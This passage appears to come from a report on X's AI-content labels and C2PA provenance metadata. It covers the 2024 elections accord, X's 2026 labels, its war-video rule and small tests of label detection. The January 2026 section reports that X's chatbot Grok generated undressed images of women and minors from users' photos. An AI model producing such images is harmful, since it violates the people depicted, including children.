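The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) lists provenance as one of its seven goals and mentions C2PA by name. The signatories promise to support technology that identifies AI images or certifies where content came from, which "could include" signed metadata such as C2PA's or watermarks such as Google's SynthID. Platforms also promise to try to detect deceptive election content, and this "might include" reading the identifiers that AI companies attach to their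 output. A platform could therefore meet these commitments without reading a Content Credential. The accord was voluntary, and its commitments ran only through 2024.

X reported little about what it did to meet its commitments under the AI Elections Accord. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the signatories' own accounts with their promises and found that X's reply to Senator Mark Warner covered only some of its commitments on detection. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific mechanism. LinkedIn was much more concrete, citing its "cr" pin in its entry in the accord's *Progress by company*.

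### January 2026: Grok and the "edited visuals" warning

In January 2026 X faced a scandal over images made by its own chatbot, Grok. Users were uploading photographs of women and minors and having Grok undress them. Musk restricted the tool after a backlash, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026), which also reported bans in a few Asian countries and a European Union investigation. The EU had been investigating X's content moderation since December 2023.

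TechCrunch's *Elon Musk teases a new image-labeling system for X* cites these images as evidence that X rarely enforces its rule on inauthentic media. But they don't test the rule well, because its section on manipulated media covers media "shared as authentic", and someone who openly asks Grok to alter a photograph is not necessarily passing the result off as real. X was also already watermarking Grok's output. The images harmed the people in them even when every viewer knew they were fake, so better provenance would have helped little.

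On 28 January Musk posted "Edited visuals warning" above an announcement by DogeDesigner, an anonymous account that often introduces X's features. DogeDesigner wrote that X now put a clear warning on posts that used fake or edited visuals to trick people, and showed a video with a "Manipulated Media" tag under it. TechCrunch pointed out that Twitter had labeled such posts years earlier. X did not explain how it chose posts for the warning, whether ordinary Photoshop edits counted, or whether authors could dispute a label. PetaPixel noted that a manipulated photograph of an arrested protester, which the White House had shared, carried no warning.

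BuzzInContent (2026) described the label as automatic, but neither Musk nor DogeDesigner seems to have given details that confirm this. The example shows only that the label existed.

### March 2026: a voluntary label and a rule for war videos

In February the app researcher Nima Owji found an unreleased switch in X's software that would let users mark a post as containing AI-generated material. Social Media Today reported that X did not yet require this disclosure. Techyes' *X is working on ‘Made with AI’ labels* (2026), which carries a short item from The Verge, suggested that X might be responding to an Indian order that social platforms adopt provenance systems like C2PA. X does not seem to have confirmed this, and an optional switch would be a weak response to such an order.

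The switch was live by 3 March, alongside a new label for paid partnerships. Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) reported that the AI label was optional and that users could also add it to their old posts. X set no general penalty for leaving it off. Roboin's *What does "Made with AI" on X posts mean* (2026) warned that a post without the label might still involve AI, and that the label did not show whether AI had made the whole picture or retouched part of it.

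On 3 March, days after the United States and Israel launched airstrikes in Iran, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that anyone who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that they were made with AI would lose their share of revenue for 90 days. A second violation would make the exclusion permanent. X would find such videos through Community Notes, or through "meta data (or other signals)" from AI tools, as quoted by 404 Media (2026). The penalty was harsher than the one from October 2023, under which a user lost only the revenue from the corrected post.

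The narrow rule does not remove the videos, and it cannot penalize accounts that earn no money from X, which are most accounts. heise's *X requires AI labeling for war videos* called it X's first explicit duty to label AI content, but noted that Bier had not defined "armed conflict" and that the rule was not yet in X's official guidelines. The rule also covers only AI-generated videos, so it would not have applied to the Syrian boy or the video game clip of 2023.

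Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, checked how much Community Notes would catch. In the first days of the war they found 11 posts with a visible note about misleading or undisclosed AI media, which had more than 36 million views. At least 38 more posts, with 47 million views, had a proposed note of this kind that too few people had rated for X to show it. If X acts only on visible notes, as they presumed, it would have missed more than three-quarters of the posts in this small sample unless metadata revealed the use of AI. The penalty did at least target the right accounts, since every account in the sample with a visible note had a blue check and could earn money from its posts.

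### Does X read Content Credentials?

Later in March, users began reporting "Made with AI" labels on posts where they had not switched the label on. Bier defended the automatic labels in general terms. The best public evidence of how they work is a small experiment in Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts*, first published on 24 March. The blogger found "C2PA_AI_DETECTED" in the internal name of the pop-up that tells users X has detected AI content. The blogger then uploaded one image each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. ChatGPT and Gemini write C2PA metadata into their images and Grok does not, but X labeled only the ChatGPT image.

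Roboin concluded that X might use C2PA data but did not seem to rely on it alone. But the three results fit a system that reads only metadata fairly well. The Grok image had no metadata. Gemini's metadata is harder to read, because OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA specification, according to IPTC (2026). Pinterest, which certainly reads C2PA data, also recognized OpenAI's images but not Google's. A commercial detector that examines the image itself had rated all three pictures as AI-made with 99.9% confidence, so X should have caught all three if it had been running a comparable detector.

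User reports complicate this explanation. Some people said X had labeled their Gemini images, and others said it had labeled pictures made without any AI. Metadata could still explain both. Google's software may not write the same record everywhere, and a photographer who removes a passer-by with Google's Magic Eraser may not realize that the tool uses AI and records its use. Metadata is also easy to lose before a file reaches X. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform could strip the data. X may also use other signals, as Bier's announcement of the war rule implied.

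X therefore probably reads at least some C2PA metadata, but the evidence is limited to three images and the name of a pop-up message. A larger test would settle the matter, but the main audits of AI labels leave X out. In 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which correctly labeled 169 of them. Indicator chose companies that had promised to label synthetic media. It repeated the audit on the same five platforms in March 2026 with more than 200 new files. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 images.

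The only known test that includes X predates its automatic labels. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms. X showed no warning and, like the other seven, stripped the credentials. The article also gives a second press account of Twitter's departure from C2PA. It says Twitter was a member until Musk acquired the company, though it describes Twitter as a general member rather than a steering one.

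X may have stopped stripping credentials since then, but the labels are not evidence of this, because LinkedIn shows its pin and still strips the data. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

Coalition membership does not guarantee good labeling either. TikTok agreed in May 2024 to label AI content using Content Credentials (Fortune, 2024) and joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, but it labeled only about a third of the files in Indicator's March audit.

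### Why an AI label is narrower than a history

Even if X's detector worked perfectly, it would not flag the photojournalist's old flood picture when someone reposts it as new, because the picture was not made or edited with AI. X could read the credential, find no mention of AI and never show the reader the date, in which case the newspaper would get no benefit from having signed the photograph.

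A yes-or-no label can also mislead people about genuine photographs. After Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label in 2024, PetaPixel reported that photographers found it on pictures they had barely edited, sometimes only cropped in Photoshop. Meta later changed the wording to "AI info". A reader who could open the editing history would see that the photographer had only cropped the picture. The problem is worse for people who post on X, since Roboin found that they could not remove a label X had added automatically.

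A California law reported by The Washington Post requires large online platforms to make "conspicuously available" any information that could indicate whether someone altered content or generated it with AI, which goes further than an AI label. The Post did not say which of the eight platforms it tested the law would cover, but X is an obvious candidate.

X may be moving toward fuller labels. At an industry conference in New York on 10 November 2026, its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples of labels that would explain how a post used AI and why X had flagged it. Hutchinson reported that creators would have more opportunity to contest a label, and that X could train its system on their objections. O'Herlihy also said X was relying more on automated tagging because it was much faster. The labels were still in development, and the examples covered AI use, not who took a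 photograph or when.
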